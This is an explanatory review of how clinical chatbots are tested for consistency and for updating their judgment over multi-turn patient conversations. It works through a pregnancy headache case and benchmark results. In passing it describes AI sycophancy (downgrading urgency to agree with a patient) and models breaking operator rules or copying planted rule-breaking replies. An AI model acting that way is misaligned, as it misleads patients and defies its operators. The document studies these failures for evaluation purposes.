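# Evaluating whether clinical language models stay consistent and update their reasoning as new patient information arrives

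## What does it mean for a clinical language model to stay consistent and to update?

Clinical language models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that patients and clinicians use for medical questions. The information they work from rarely arrives all at once. A patient mentions a complaint, then a symptom, then a test result or a correction, and the model has to reply each time with what it has so far. A good reply keeps what the facts still support from earlier replies and drops the rest. Measuring whether models do both is hard because a model can score well on one by failing at the other.

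### A headache in four turns

In an invented case, a woman writes to a chatbot one afternoon about a mild headache that began at lunchtime, and asks if she can take ibuprofen. She sends three more messages before the evening is over. Each message and the chatbot's reply to it make up one turn.

| Turn | New information | What should stay | What should change | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild headache since lunchtime | Nothing to keep yet | A first judgment: probably a tension headache | Low, with a list of warning signs |
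| 2 | Blood pressure at home is 118/76 | The judgment and the advice | Almost nothing | Low |
| 3 | She is 30 weeks pregnant | The headache's history and the reading | The ibuprofen advice, and the list of possible causes | Higher: call the maternity unit today, repeat the reading |
| 4 | Flashing lights in her vision | The pregnancy, the reading, the warning against ibuprofen | The level of urgency | Immediate care |

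The reading at turn 2 is well below 140/90, the threshold for high blood pressure set by NICE (2019), the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. The model therefore doesn't need to change its advice because of the reading. The pregnancy, however, changes what the earlier facts mean. Ibuprofen is an NSAID, one of a family of painkillers that can harm an unborn baby's kidneys. In *Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAIDs)*, a safety communication from October 2020, the FDA, the US drug regulator, tells women not to use these drugs from 20 weeks of pregnancy unless a professional advises it. Advice that was reasonable at turn 1 is now wrong, and the model should withdraw it without waiting for her to ask again.

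Pregnancy also raises the possibility of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder that NICE defines as new high blood pressure after 20 weeks together with protein in the urine or signs of problems in the mother's organs or the placenta. One normal blood pressure reading in the afternoon makes it less likely but can't rule out a rise by the evening. The patient then reports flashing lights. NICE advises pregnant women with that symptom to see a healthcare professional immediately, and *Urgent Maternal Warning Signs and Symptoms*, a list from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives the same advice. Migraine can also cause flashing lights, but the model doesn't need to identify the cause before changing its assessment of urgency.

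### Four properties that come apart

Researchers test a model on a case like this by stopping at checkpoints to ask for its current judgment. The diagnosis, urgency level or probability it gives is its belief. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, use the word in this operational sense, without claiming that models have human-like mental states. Ideally, they write, a model should keep a judgment that remains supported, revise one that new evidence contradicts, and match the size of the revision to the strength of the evidence.

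The headache case requires four separate properties. The first is memory. The pregnancy and the blood pressure of 118/76 should still be available to the model at turn 4, which a tester can check by asking about them. The other three are keeping a supported judgment at turn 2, revising an unsupported one at turn 3, and acting safely on a new symptom at turn 4.

A model can have any of these without the rest. It might correctly repeat the week of pregnancy and the blood pressure at turn 4 and still diagnose a tension headache. It might add pre-eclampsia to its list at turn 3 without withdrawing the ibuprofen advice it gave two turns earlier. A model that sends every patient to hospital will act safely at turn 4, but it would also have sent this patient there at turn 1 for a mild headache of a few hours.

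Consistency means keeping judgments, remembered facts and the quality of answers steady where nothing relevant has changed. Belief revision means any change in a stated belief after new input, whether right or wrong. If the woman had written at turn 4 that the flashing lights were surely just tiredness, and the model had judged her case less urgent to agree with her, that would also be belief revision. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means moving towards what a user says or wants without a good reason in the evidence.

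Suppose a model answers "tension headache, not urgent" at all four checkpoints. Its answer doesn't change at any of the three steps between checkpoints, so a score that counts unchanged answers gives it 100%. But its urgency rating is right at the first two checkpoints and wrong at the last two, and the last error could kill the woman or her baby. Assigning less urgency than a patient's condition requires is called under-triage. Many studies express urgency as an acuity label, here a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale for sorting patients in emergency departments. On that scale, an under-triaged patient's number is too high.

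Physicians, too, sometimes keep a diagnosis when new evidence points against it. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a 44-year-old man with two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy suggested inflamed blood vessels, and his doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis. He felt better on steroids. Repeat scans showed the masses growing, yet over the following months his doctors stopped describing the diagnosis as provisional in the chart and stopped thinking of it that way. The diagnosis stayed the same until a second biopsy, four months after he first came in, found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Newman-Toker attributes the error to the team giving too little weight to the scans and too much to the improvement on steroids, which relieve symptoms in many conditions, including brain tumours with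 swelling.

In his commentary, he blames two errors that people often treat as one. Even UCSF's *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text on diagnostic error, defines them separately in its prose but puts them in a single row of its table. Anchoring means giving early information or an early judgment more weight than later evidence warrants. Premature closure means committing to a conclusion before there is enough information for it. A tester has to supply later evidence to detect anchoring, but premature closure can happen at the first turn. For example, a model that recommends ibuprofen without asking about pregnancy has committed too early, whatever the woman says next.

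The opposite of closing early is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that none of the offered answers fits. Doctors can do something similar with the label "not yet diagnosed", which Newman-Toker recommends for cases that are still unclear. It would be sensible for a model to abstain from a diagnosis at turn 1 but dangerous for it to abstain from advice at turn 4, so a tester has to specify what the model may decline to answer.

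### Why examinations cannot show this

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* that language models reach near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but argue that these exams reflect clinical practice poorly. The exams fall short partly because each question supplies the whole case in one paragraph, usually with a list of answers to choose from.

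When the headache case is written as a single question, the model no longer has to update. The question might be, "A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has a headache and flashing lights, and her blood pressure was 118/76 this afternoon. What should she do?" A model could answer this correctly and still, in a conversation where the same facts emerge gradually, fail to withdraw its earlier advice to take ibuprofen. Updating is a change from one belief to another, so a test that checks the model's answer only once cannot measure it.

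Two earlier studies showed that the format makes a real difference to scores. Both tested models that developers have long since replaced, so the results are a poor guide to current systems, but the studies' designs are still worth knowing.

In January 2025 Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, presented CRAFT-MD, which turns written case descriptions (vignettes) into conversations. They took 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from US licensing-exam questions. One language model played the patient and answered in lay terms from the vignette. The model under test asked questions until it was confident and then gave a diagnosis. Where there were no answer options, another language model decided whether that diagnosis matched the correct one. Researchers call a grader of this kind an LLM judge, and in a sample that dermatologists checked,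 this one agreed with them 93% of the time. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had these accuracies:

| What GPT-4 had to work from | Four answer options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| The full written vignette | 0.820 | 0.486 |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 0.627 | 0.264 |
| The facts from that conversation, as one paragraph | 0.669 | 0.272 |
| The patient's opening complaint only | 0.520 | 0.133 |

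For the third row, Johri and colleagues had the conversation rewritten as a single paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed. If GPT-4's main difficulty was combining scattered facts, the paragraph should have restored most of the lost accuracy. It recovered 0.042 of the 0.193 lost, or about a fifth, and the gain was not statistically significant without answer options. That suggests most of the loss came from facts that never surfaced in the conversation. The dermatologists' review supports this interpretation. They found that a physician could name a single most likely diagnosis at the point where the model stopped in only 53% of the GPT-4 conversations they checked. Some of the vignettes contained too little information to allow one, so the model's questioning doesn't explain the whole shortfall, but much of it looks like premature closure.

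Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the records of 2,400 real patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. Privacy rules prevented them from sending the data to commercial services, so they tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and models derived from it. The models were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate when they had to request examinations and tests themselves than when they received all the information upfront (45.5% versus 58.8% for Llama 2 Chat).

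They then changed only the order of the information. The patient's account always came first, and the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging followed in every possible sequence. This is about as clean a test of consistency as one can build, because no medical argument could justify a different diagnosis when the evidence is the same. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18.0 points. The largest differences for the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points, and no single order was best for every disease.

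The models also tended to do worse when given more information. They usually did best with the patient's account and one kind of test result. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed pancreatitis 21.6 points more accurately from laboratory results alone than from everything together. Hager and colleagues read this as an inability to focus on the key facts. Part of the cause may be simpler, since these models often couldn't tell whether a laboratory value was high or low even with the normal range printed beside it.

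Neither study quite tests updating, though. Both required only one diagnosis, at the end, and in both the patient's condition stayed the same. Hager and colleagues kept only the first value of any repeated laboratory test, so no patient in their data gets better or worse. Both studies therefore measured how models handle a fixed case presented in pieces. Not all newer models show the drop. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher on diagnosis in a live encounter than with a full intake summary, while DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 64.2% with the summary to 18.0% in the encounter.

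### Three yardsticks

To call a change of belief right or wrong, a tester needs something to hold it against. Studies of unfolding cases use three yardsticks.

One is a physician's reply, either what a doctor wrote at that point in the case or the label an expert gave it. The physician can judge what was sensible given the information available at the time, but physicians also fix on early impressions and settle on a diagnosis too soon. Newman-Toker cites typical estimates of 10–15% for the diagnostic error rate.

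A study can also score a model against a recorded outcome. Zeng and Zhang, for example, took intensive-care records, asked models for the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, and scored the answers against what happened. This doesn't depend on one expert's opinion of the model's answer, though putting someone on a ventilator is a physician's decision, so the outcome itself still depends on opinion. An outcome is also weak evidence about a single forecast. If a model correctly puts the risk at 20%, one in five such patients will still end up on a ventilator, and for those patients the forecast will look bad. Physicians' replies and recorded outcomes are both reference answers, the general term for whatever a study scores a model against.

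The last standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a probability should move when new evidence arrives. It requires a starting probability and a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, but no doctor's judgement or known outcome. Those numbers are often hard to get. The rule also checks only the update, so a model can pass by updating correctly from an absurd first estimate.

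The same answer can score differently under different standards. Suppose the woman with the headache goes to hospital and is diagnosed with migraine. Judged by that outcome, the model's four "not urgent" answers were correct. But any physician following the NICE guidance would have sent her to hospital at turn 4, and would mark the "not urgent" answer there as a serious failure.

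## How is consistency across a patient conversation measured?

Researchers grade every reply a model gives in a conversation and compare the grades from turn to turn to see whether quality holds steady. They test memory by putting a fact early in a long conversation and ending with a message that can't be answered properly without that fact.

### Grading every reply against a physician's

ThReadMed-QA is a collection of real conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people post health questions and medical professionals reply. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations*, describe 2,437 threads containing 8,204 pairs of a patient's message and a professional's reply. These are the threads, only about a quarter of the 9,741 collected, in which a professional answered every patient message.

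The team has produced two sets of results from the threads. The March 2026 results measure how well models match the professional at each turn and include two new consistency metrics. The July 2026 results measure how often models correct a patient's false belief, so they don't replace the March results.

In March the team tested five models on 238 threads of at least three turns each, with 948 patient messages in total. Each model replied to the opening post and then to each later patient message in turn, with the conversation so far included. The patient messages were the ones originally sent to the professional, so they stayed the same whatever the model wrote.

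An LLM judge (GPT-4o) then compared each reply with the professional's and gave it one of three scores:

| Score | What the reply has to be like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Same core explanation, next steps and urgency as the professional's, with any warnings the professional gave and no factual errors |
| 0.5 | Relevant and partly useful, but missing a warning or a key recommendation, too reassuring, or too generic to act on |
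| 0 | About the wrong problem, or containing an error that could do harm, or dangerously too calm or too alarming |

Suppose the pregnant woman with the headache had posted on the forum, and at turn 3 a physician told her to avoid ibuprofen and call the maternity unit that day. A model that explains pre-eclampsia well and tells her to call, but omits the warning about ibuprofen, would score 0.5. A model that tells her to rest and drink water would score 0.

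Averaged over conversations and multiplied by 100, the March scores were as follows:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turns 4–6 | Fully correct, all turns | Wrong, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 41.2% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 18.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 12.9% | 21.5% |
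| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 6.2% | 21.7% |

All five models did significantly worse at the third turn than at the first, and the share of wrong answers roughly tripled. Scores change little after the third turn, but only 109 of the 238 threads have a fourth turn and 40 have a sixth. The later figures therefore come from a smaller and different set of conversations.

The team sees a trade-off here, because the two models that start highest also fall furthest. The evidence is fairly weak, since there are only five models and the weaker ones have less room to fall. Llama 3.3 couldn't lose 25 points, as Claude Haiku did, without getting more than half of its third-turn answers wrong. GPT-5 also still has the highest score at the third turn, and that score is higher than three of the other models scored on the opening question.

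All of these scores depend on the forum replies being good. The dataset's public page, *ThreadMed-QA*, warns against treating the replies as clinical ground truth. Moderators check credentials, but the responders include nurses and physician assistants as well as physicians. The threads also keep the replies that forum users voted up, which may not be the best medical advice. The replies are short, averaging 62 words, while the models' averages range from 227 to 386.

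A short reply contains only some of the things a good clinician might say, and the model has to predict which ones. For 449 of the 948 messages, none of the five models gave a fully correct answer. The team interprets this as a gap between models and physicians, which is probably true in part. But another physician answering the same message without seeing the first reply would also miss some of its points. Without a second physician's score on the same threads, we cannot know how much of the gap is due to the models.

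This problem probably gets worse later in a conversation. An opening post usually describes a complaint and asks about it. Later messages may say only "That makes sense" or thank the model, but under the rubric the model must still volunteer any important warning that the physician chose to add at that point. A model that answers "You're welcome, I hope you feel better soon" can lose half a mark or a full mark.

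### The gap between the best and worst reply

The team's first metric is the Conversational Consistency Score, or CCS. For each conversation, one takes the highest and lowest scores that any reply received and finds the gap between them. The CCS is 1 minus the average gap:

CCS = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (highest score in conversation i − lowest score in conversation i)

N is the number of conversations, and the sum runs over all of them. For example, suppose a model has two three-turn conversations, one scored (1, 0.5, 0) and the other (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The average score is 0.5 in both. The gap is 1 − 0 = 1 in the first and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, so their individual CCS values would be 0 and 1. The model's CCS over both would be 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

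On the 238 threads, with everything again multiplied by 100, the weakest model came out as the most consistent:

| Model | CCS | Best reply, average | Worst reply, average | Conversations with both a fully correct and a wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9 | 59.0 | 22.9 | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 73.7 | 34.2 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.1 | 67.9 | 25.0 | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 87.6 | 39.1 | 16.8% |
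| Claude Haiku | 45.2 | 82.1 | 27.3 | 27.7% |

Llama 3.3 ranks first for consistency because its replies are steadily mediocre, as the team points out. The judge gave 72% of them half marks. A patient would be wrong to choose it for its consistency, since GPT-5's worst reply in a conversation is on average better than Llama's worst, and its best is much better than Llama's best.

With only three possible scores, the gap in any conversation is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the share of conversations with each gap can be worked out from the table. GPT-5's average gap is 0.485, and 16.8% of its conversations have a gap of 1. About 63% must therefore have a gap of 0.5, which leaves about 20% in which every reply got the same score. For Llama 3.3, every reply got the same score in about 36% of conversations. So the usual inconsistency in a GPT-5 conversation is half a mark, which might be a single missing warning.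 Swings from fully correct to wrong are more worrying, and they happen in about one in six GPT-5 conversations and more than one in four Claude Haiku conversations.

A model's CCS can fall when its replies improve. If three replies in a conversation score (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), improving the first to 1 lowers the CCS from 1 to 0.5. Three wrong replies in a row would have a perfect CCS, so the CCS is meaningful only alongside the average score.

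Longer conversations also tend to lower the CCS, because an extra turn can widen the gap between a model's best and worst replies but can never narrow it. GPT-5's replies were fully correct 41.2% of the time, half right 47.5% of the time and wrong 11.3% of the time. If chance alone decided which reply came when, a model with those rates would have a CCS of about 49 in three-turn conversations and about 27 in six-turn conversations, although its replies would be equally good in both. The comparison between the five models is fair because they all had the same threads. But a CCS from one dataset can't be compared with a CCS from another with longer conversations, and a developer who tracks the score over time has to keep the lengths fixed.

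The biggest limitation of the CCS is that it doesn't measure whether two replies agree. The judge's prompt contains the patient's message, the physician's reply and the model's reply, but not the earlier turns. Suppose a model tells a patient at turn 2 that she has a tension headache and at turn 3 that she has a migraine, though she has reported nothing new. If each reply misses one warning, both get 0.5, so the gap is zero and the conversation counts as perfectly consistent.

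To catch that contradiction, a judge would have to compare the two replies and decide whether anything the patient said in between justifies the change. This is harder to grade because some contradictions are appropriate, such as withdrawing the ibuprofen advice once the pregnancy is known. The CCS measures how steady the quality of the replies is, which patients care about, but it can't show whether a model keeps a judgment that is still supported.

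### Does one wrong reply lead to another?

If a model gets turn 2 wrong, its wrong reply becomes part of the conversation it reads before turn 3, so the error could spread. The team's second metric, the Error Propagation Rate or EPR, is supposed to capture this. It is the probability that a wrong reply follows a wrong reply:

EPR = P(score at turn t+1 is 0, given that the score at turn t is 0)

The team compares this with how often a wrong reply follows a fully correct one and calls the ratio the amplification factor.

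| Model | Wrong after a wrong reply (EPR) | Wrong after a fully correct reply | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 6.3% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 8.3% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 13.3% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 40.7% | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.9 |

These numbers don't establish that errors spread, because some threads are harder than others, and that alone can produce the same pattern.

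In a hypothetical set of threads, half are easy, with a 10% chance of a wrong reply at every turn, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Earlier replies have no influence on later ones. Out of 1,000 replies, split evenly between the two kinds of thread, the model gets 50 wrong in the easy threads and 250 in the hard ones. On the turns after those 300 wrong replies, it gets about 5 of 50 wrong in the easy threads and 125 of 250 in the hard ones, for a total of 130 out of 300, or 43%. After the 700 correct replies, it gets about 45 of 450 wrong in the easy threads and 125 of 250 in the hard ones, for a total of 170 out of 700, or 24%.

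So earlier errors appear to cause later ones, even though no reply affects any other. A thread with one wrong reply is probably a hard thread, so its later replies are also more likely to be wrong.

The same mechanism can produce a ratio as large as GPT-5's. Suppose 80% of threads are easy, with 50% of replies fully correct and 4% wrong, and the other 20% are hard, with 5% of replies fully correct and 40% wrong. Overall, 41% of replies are then fully correct and 11% are wrong, nearly the same as GPT-5's real rates. After a wrong reply, the next is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 4.9% after a fully correct reply, an amplification of 6.1. The 30% is lower than GPT-5's measured 38.6% but within the team's 95% confidence interval of 27.1% to 50.0%.

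GPT-5's errors may still spread, since the EPR would look much the same either way. The consistency scores give some evidence that the threads differ in difficulty. If GPT-5's replies were scattered at random over threads of the lengths tested, its CCS would be about 41. Its actual CCS is 51.5, so replies within a thread are more alike than chance would make them. Spreading errors could cause some of that likeness, but so could some threads having easier questions than others.

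The amplification factor also makes the best model, GPT-5, look the worst. GPT-5's chance of a second error is about average for the five models, and its ratio is the highest only because it goes wrong after a fully correct reply just 6.3% of the time. If a developer halved that rate and changed nothing else, patients would get better answers, but the amplification factor would double to about 12.

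To find out whether errors spread, one has to take the same thread at the same turn and change only what came before.

### Swapping in the physician's earlier replies

The team tried this in March. They went back to the same threads and replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the physician's, then asked the model to answer the patient's next message. (Researchers call an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system an ablation.) The model now had a history without its own mistakes. If those mistakes had caused the decline, scores should have recovered. The team graded 710 replies this way. These are the results at the third turn:

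| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3, after its own replies | Turn 3, after the physician's replies | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 | +2.9 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 | −4.4 |

Three of the five models did worse when given the physician's replies. Only Claude Haiku improved significantly, and it recovered less than 4 of the 25 points it had lost. The team concluded that most of the decline occurs because follow-up questions are inherently harder. In their view, a model's own earlier replies help it mostly as a scaffold for the next answer.

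The share of the drop attributed to question difficulty is the drop that remains after the swap divided by the original drop. For GPT-5, this is (75.2 − 50.0) / (75.2 − 59.0), or 156%, and for the other models it ranges from 66% to 164%. A share above 100% is a reason to doubt the calculation, which counts the entire remaining drop as question difficulty, including any harm done by the swap itself.

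The swap probably does some harm. GPT-5's own replies average 386 words and set out possible causes, warning signs and next steps. After the swap, it has to rebuild that analysis from about 62 words in someone else's style. It may also copy that style, because language models often continue in the manner of the conversation so far. After two terse replies, it may write another, leave out a warning and lose half a mark, even if its medical reasoning is as good as before.

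On this reading, the fall from 59.0 to 50.0 comes mainly from unfamiliar context, and question difficulty explains less of it than the team thinks. The results across models only partly support this. Claude Haiku fits, since it writes the shortest replies of the five and is the only one that clearly gained. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did not decline, even though it writes longer replies than Llama 3.3 or GPT-4o.

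Replacing the model's earlier replies with the physician's should also have helped every model, because it makes the conversation coherent again. Patients wrote their follow-up messages to the physician, so when the history contains the model's own replies, a patient may ask about a test or drug that only the physician mentioned.

The swap removes the model's errors and makes the conversation coherent, both of which should raise the score. It also removes the model's own analysis and changes the style, which could lower the score. The −9.0 for GPT-5 is the net result, so its earlier mistakes may well have lowered its score by several points, with the other changes hiding that effect.

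Three more conditions would help separate these explanations. Researchers could rewrite the physician's reply in the model's usual length and layout, keeping the medical content. If the score recovers, style and length were the problem. They could also give the model the follow-up message with a neutral summary of the facts and no earlier replies, which would measure the question's difficulty more directly. Finally, they could insert a single error into a good reply by the model, similar to experiments that alter only a model's own earlier estimate.

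Even a clean measure of difficulty would mix follow-ups that are medically hard with those that are hard because the physician's reply is difficult to predict, as when the patient has only said thank you. A lower score for the second reason doesn't mean the model has become less safe.

The July results leave the question less settled. Patients often include a false belief in their questions, such as "since ibuprofen is safe in pregnancy, how many can I take?" A good reply corrects the belief before discussing the dose. Munnangi and Savage found that GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected such beliefs about 85% of the time in opening questions, but only about half the time within two follow-ups. They again replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians', and this time attributed much of the decline to errors spreading from earlier turns. The models still made mistakes even with the physicians'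 replies.

The two conclusions differ although the threads are the same. Both could be true, because correcting a false belief is a narrower task than matching everything in a physician's reply. A model that fails to correct the belief at turn 1 might be more likely to fail again later. But the swap's benefit in July has a simpler explanation. If the physician has already corrected the belief at turn 1, the model can repeat that correction from its history, which would raise the score even if the model's own earlier errors had never influenced its later replies.

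Together, the two sets of results are good evidence that these models' answers match physicians' answers less well after the opening question, but they don't show why.

### Remembering what the patient said

A model can remember every fact and still write a poor reply, so grading replies for quality tests memory only indirectly. *MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance, tests it more directly. It contains 400 medical conversations, some with images, that average 22 turns and run to at most 52. Most are health consultations with patients, and the rest are about planning treatment or monitoring recovery. Each conversation ends with a message designed to expose a particular weakness, and the model passes or fails on its reply to that message alone.

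The last messages fall into five types:

| Task | Cases | Example of a failure | GPT-5 | Best of seven leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context memory and understanding | 152 | The user has asked about several people, writes "How should he be treated?", and the model picks the wrong person | 63.2% | 63.2% (GPT-5) |
| Resistance to contextual interference | 41 | Earlier replies in the conversation break the operator's rules on style or format, and the model copies them | 61.0% | 61.0% (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
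| Self-correction, affirmation and safety defence | 63 | The operator has restricted the model to medicine, the user asks for fun games, and the model suggests some | 57.1% | 68.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Instruction clarification | 98 | An earlier turn mentions diarrhoea 7–8 times, the last message gives 3–4 times a day, and the model doesn't ask about it | 50.0% | 51.0% (Claude 4 Opus) |
| Multi-instruction response with interference | 46 | The user describes symptoms and adds that a report is on its way, and the model ignores the report | 71.7% | 71.7% (GPT-5) |

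Yang and colleagues tested 17 models and had people grade the seven leading ones. GPT-5 passed 59.75% of all cases, Claude 4 Sonnet 53.5%, Claude 4 Opus 53.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.75% and GPT-4o 31.5%. An LLM judge with written criteria for each case gave similar totals.

These percentages don't measure how often a model forgets things in ordinary use. The team used language models to generate about 13,000 conversations, picked 5,167 for medical staff to revise, and kept 400. One criterion for keeping a case was that several models had failed it, so the low scores are partly a result of the selection. If the models used for selection were also tested, this could have affected the ranking too, since a model will look worse on cases chosen because it failed them.

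The total also combines abilities that differ greatly in how much they matter to patients. A medical chatbot that recommends a board game breaks its operator's rules but hasn't lost track of a symptom. The memory task is much closer to what a patient needs. GPT-5 failed 56 of the task's 152 cases and Claude 4 Opus failed 62, a difference of only six conversations.

Mixing up people can cause harm. Suppose the woman with the headache had also asked about her husband's sore back, and several turns later wrote, "Is the ibuprofen all right then?" A model that retains both people's details but applies the question to the husband could tell a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant that ibuprofen is fine. Asking the model to repeat the facts wouldn't reveal this error, because it could still repeat them correctly.

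Of the five tasks, clarification is the closest to belief revision, and its best score is the lowest. The diarrhoea example shows why it is hard to grade. A patient who gives two different numbers may have made a mistake or may be getting better. If the patient is getting better, the later number is new evidence and the model should accept it. Asking is sensible when the conversation leaves both possibilities open. However, a model that always asked would do well on this task and would be tiresome for a patient who is recovering and says so. A fairer test would include cases in which the change is obviously real and the model should update without asking.

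In the interference task, Yang and colleagues put replies that break the operator's rules into the conversation, and describe a snowball effect in which the model starts to mirror the style of those replies. GPT-4o resisted in only 22% of cases. This makes it more plausible that GPT-5 became terse after reading physicians' terse replies, although that would be a different kind of imitation. The pass rate alone doesn't show how much the planted replies matter, since a model might break the same rules without them. The task also has 41 cases, so each one changes the pass rate by more than two percentage points.

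Some apparent forgetting seems to be a failure to work out what the remembered facts imply. Yang and colleagues ran three open models on the text-only cases with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On the memory task, Qwen3-32B rose from 41.7% to 55.6% and GLM-4.5 from 34.3% to 44.9%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B gained less than 3 points. The conversation was the same in both modes, so the models had the same information each time. With reasoning on, however, Qwen3-32B got worse at handling several instructions at once, falling from 78.3% to 69.6%, though there are few cases of that type.

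Yang and colleagues also found that scores fell as conversations got longer. Averaged over all models, performance declined between 10 and 35 turns on each of four kinds of problem that depend heavily on the earlier conversation, such as finding a detail or noticing a contradiction. The long conversations are different cases from the short ones, and they may involve more people, more diseases and more opportunities for confusion. The decline therefore doesn't establish that models lose track of things in long conversations, though they may. The follow-up questions on the forum have the same problem. One could settle it by padding a single case with harmless turns until it is two or three times as long, and asking the same final question each time.

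## Do models commit too early, and do they correct themselves?

To test whether a conversation itself makes a model perform worse, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only how the information arrives. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using non-medical tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school arithmetic. Medical researchers have since borrowed the method.

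### One task in pieces

The team cut each full instruction into pieces they call shards. The first shard makes the general request, and each later one adds a fact. In one of their arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the melting comes up last, a model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours and have to withdraw that answer one turn later. The ibuprofen advice in the headache case has the same structure.

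Each model worked from the original instruction, from all the shards listed in one message, and from one shard per turn sent by a simulated user. The list checks whether splitting the instruction damaged the task. Across 15 models, performance with the list was 95.1% of performance with the original. In conversation, the average relative drop from the original was 39%. GPT-4.1 solved 91.7% of the arithmetic problems from the original, 89.7% from the list and 70.7% in conversation.

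The team ran every task ten times in each setting to measure how well a model does on a good run separately from how consistent it is. Scores on good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could usually still solve the task, but they did so much less consistently from run to run.

Laban and colleagues think the models attempt a full answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own attempt. In an extra experiment that supports this, the simulated user repeated every shard in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when given the same list with no conversation before it. The last message contains the same facts either way, so the earlier conversation probably explains the 14-point difference. The forum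 threads did not allow such a clean comparison. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Asking the question first or last

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to medicine with a benchmark called MINT. It has 1,035 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from five existing collections. Of these questions, 600 come from MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions. A language model cut each case into shards such as the patient's history, the vital signs and the laboratory results. A typical case takes nine turns.

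The team gave the shards to 11 models in two ways. In the question-first setting, the model receives the question and answer options at the start, then one shard per turn. At each turn it can wait, answer or change its answer, and it is instructed to wait if the information is insufficient. In the question-last setting, the model receives the same shards in the same order, but the question and options arrive only at the final turn, so it cannot commit to an answer before then.

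MINT includes the same check for whether splitting the cases into shards damaged them. When the models got all the shards in one message, their accuracy averaged only 0.76 points lower than on the original question. Damaged cases are therefore unlikely to explain the results, although the check would miss a lost detail that doesn't affect the answer.

When the question came first, models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns, though timing varied widely between models. In nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average and was right 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited until turn 6.5 and was right 90% of the time. Med42-70B, a model tuned for medicine, picked an option in 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, before any facts about the patient.

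An answer based on part of a case will usually be less accurate than one based on all of it, for physicians as well as models. An early answer is more worrying if the model then sticks to it.

### The arithmetic of changed answers

GPT-5-mini's results on MedQA show how to measure this. The cases it answered fall into four groups, depending on whether its first and final answers were right:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
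|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 74.8% | 1.7% | 76.5% |
| First answer wrong | 20.0% | 3.5% | 23.5% |
| Total | 94.8% | 5.2% | 100% |

Final accuracy is the first accuracy plus the points corrected minus the points lost:

76.5 + 20.0 − 1.7 = 94.8

Judging how well GPT-5-mini revises its answers requires dividing each kind of change by the number of answers that could have changed that way. The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that end up right, which is 20.0 / 23.5, or 85%. The loss rate is the share of right first answers that end up wrong, which is 1.7 / 76.5, or 2.2%. By these measures, the model revises very well.

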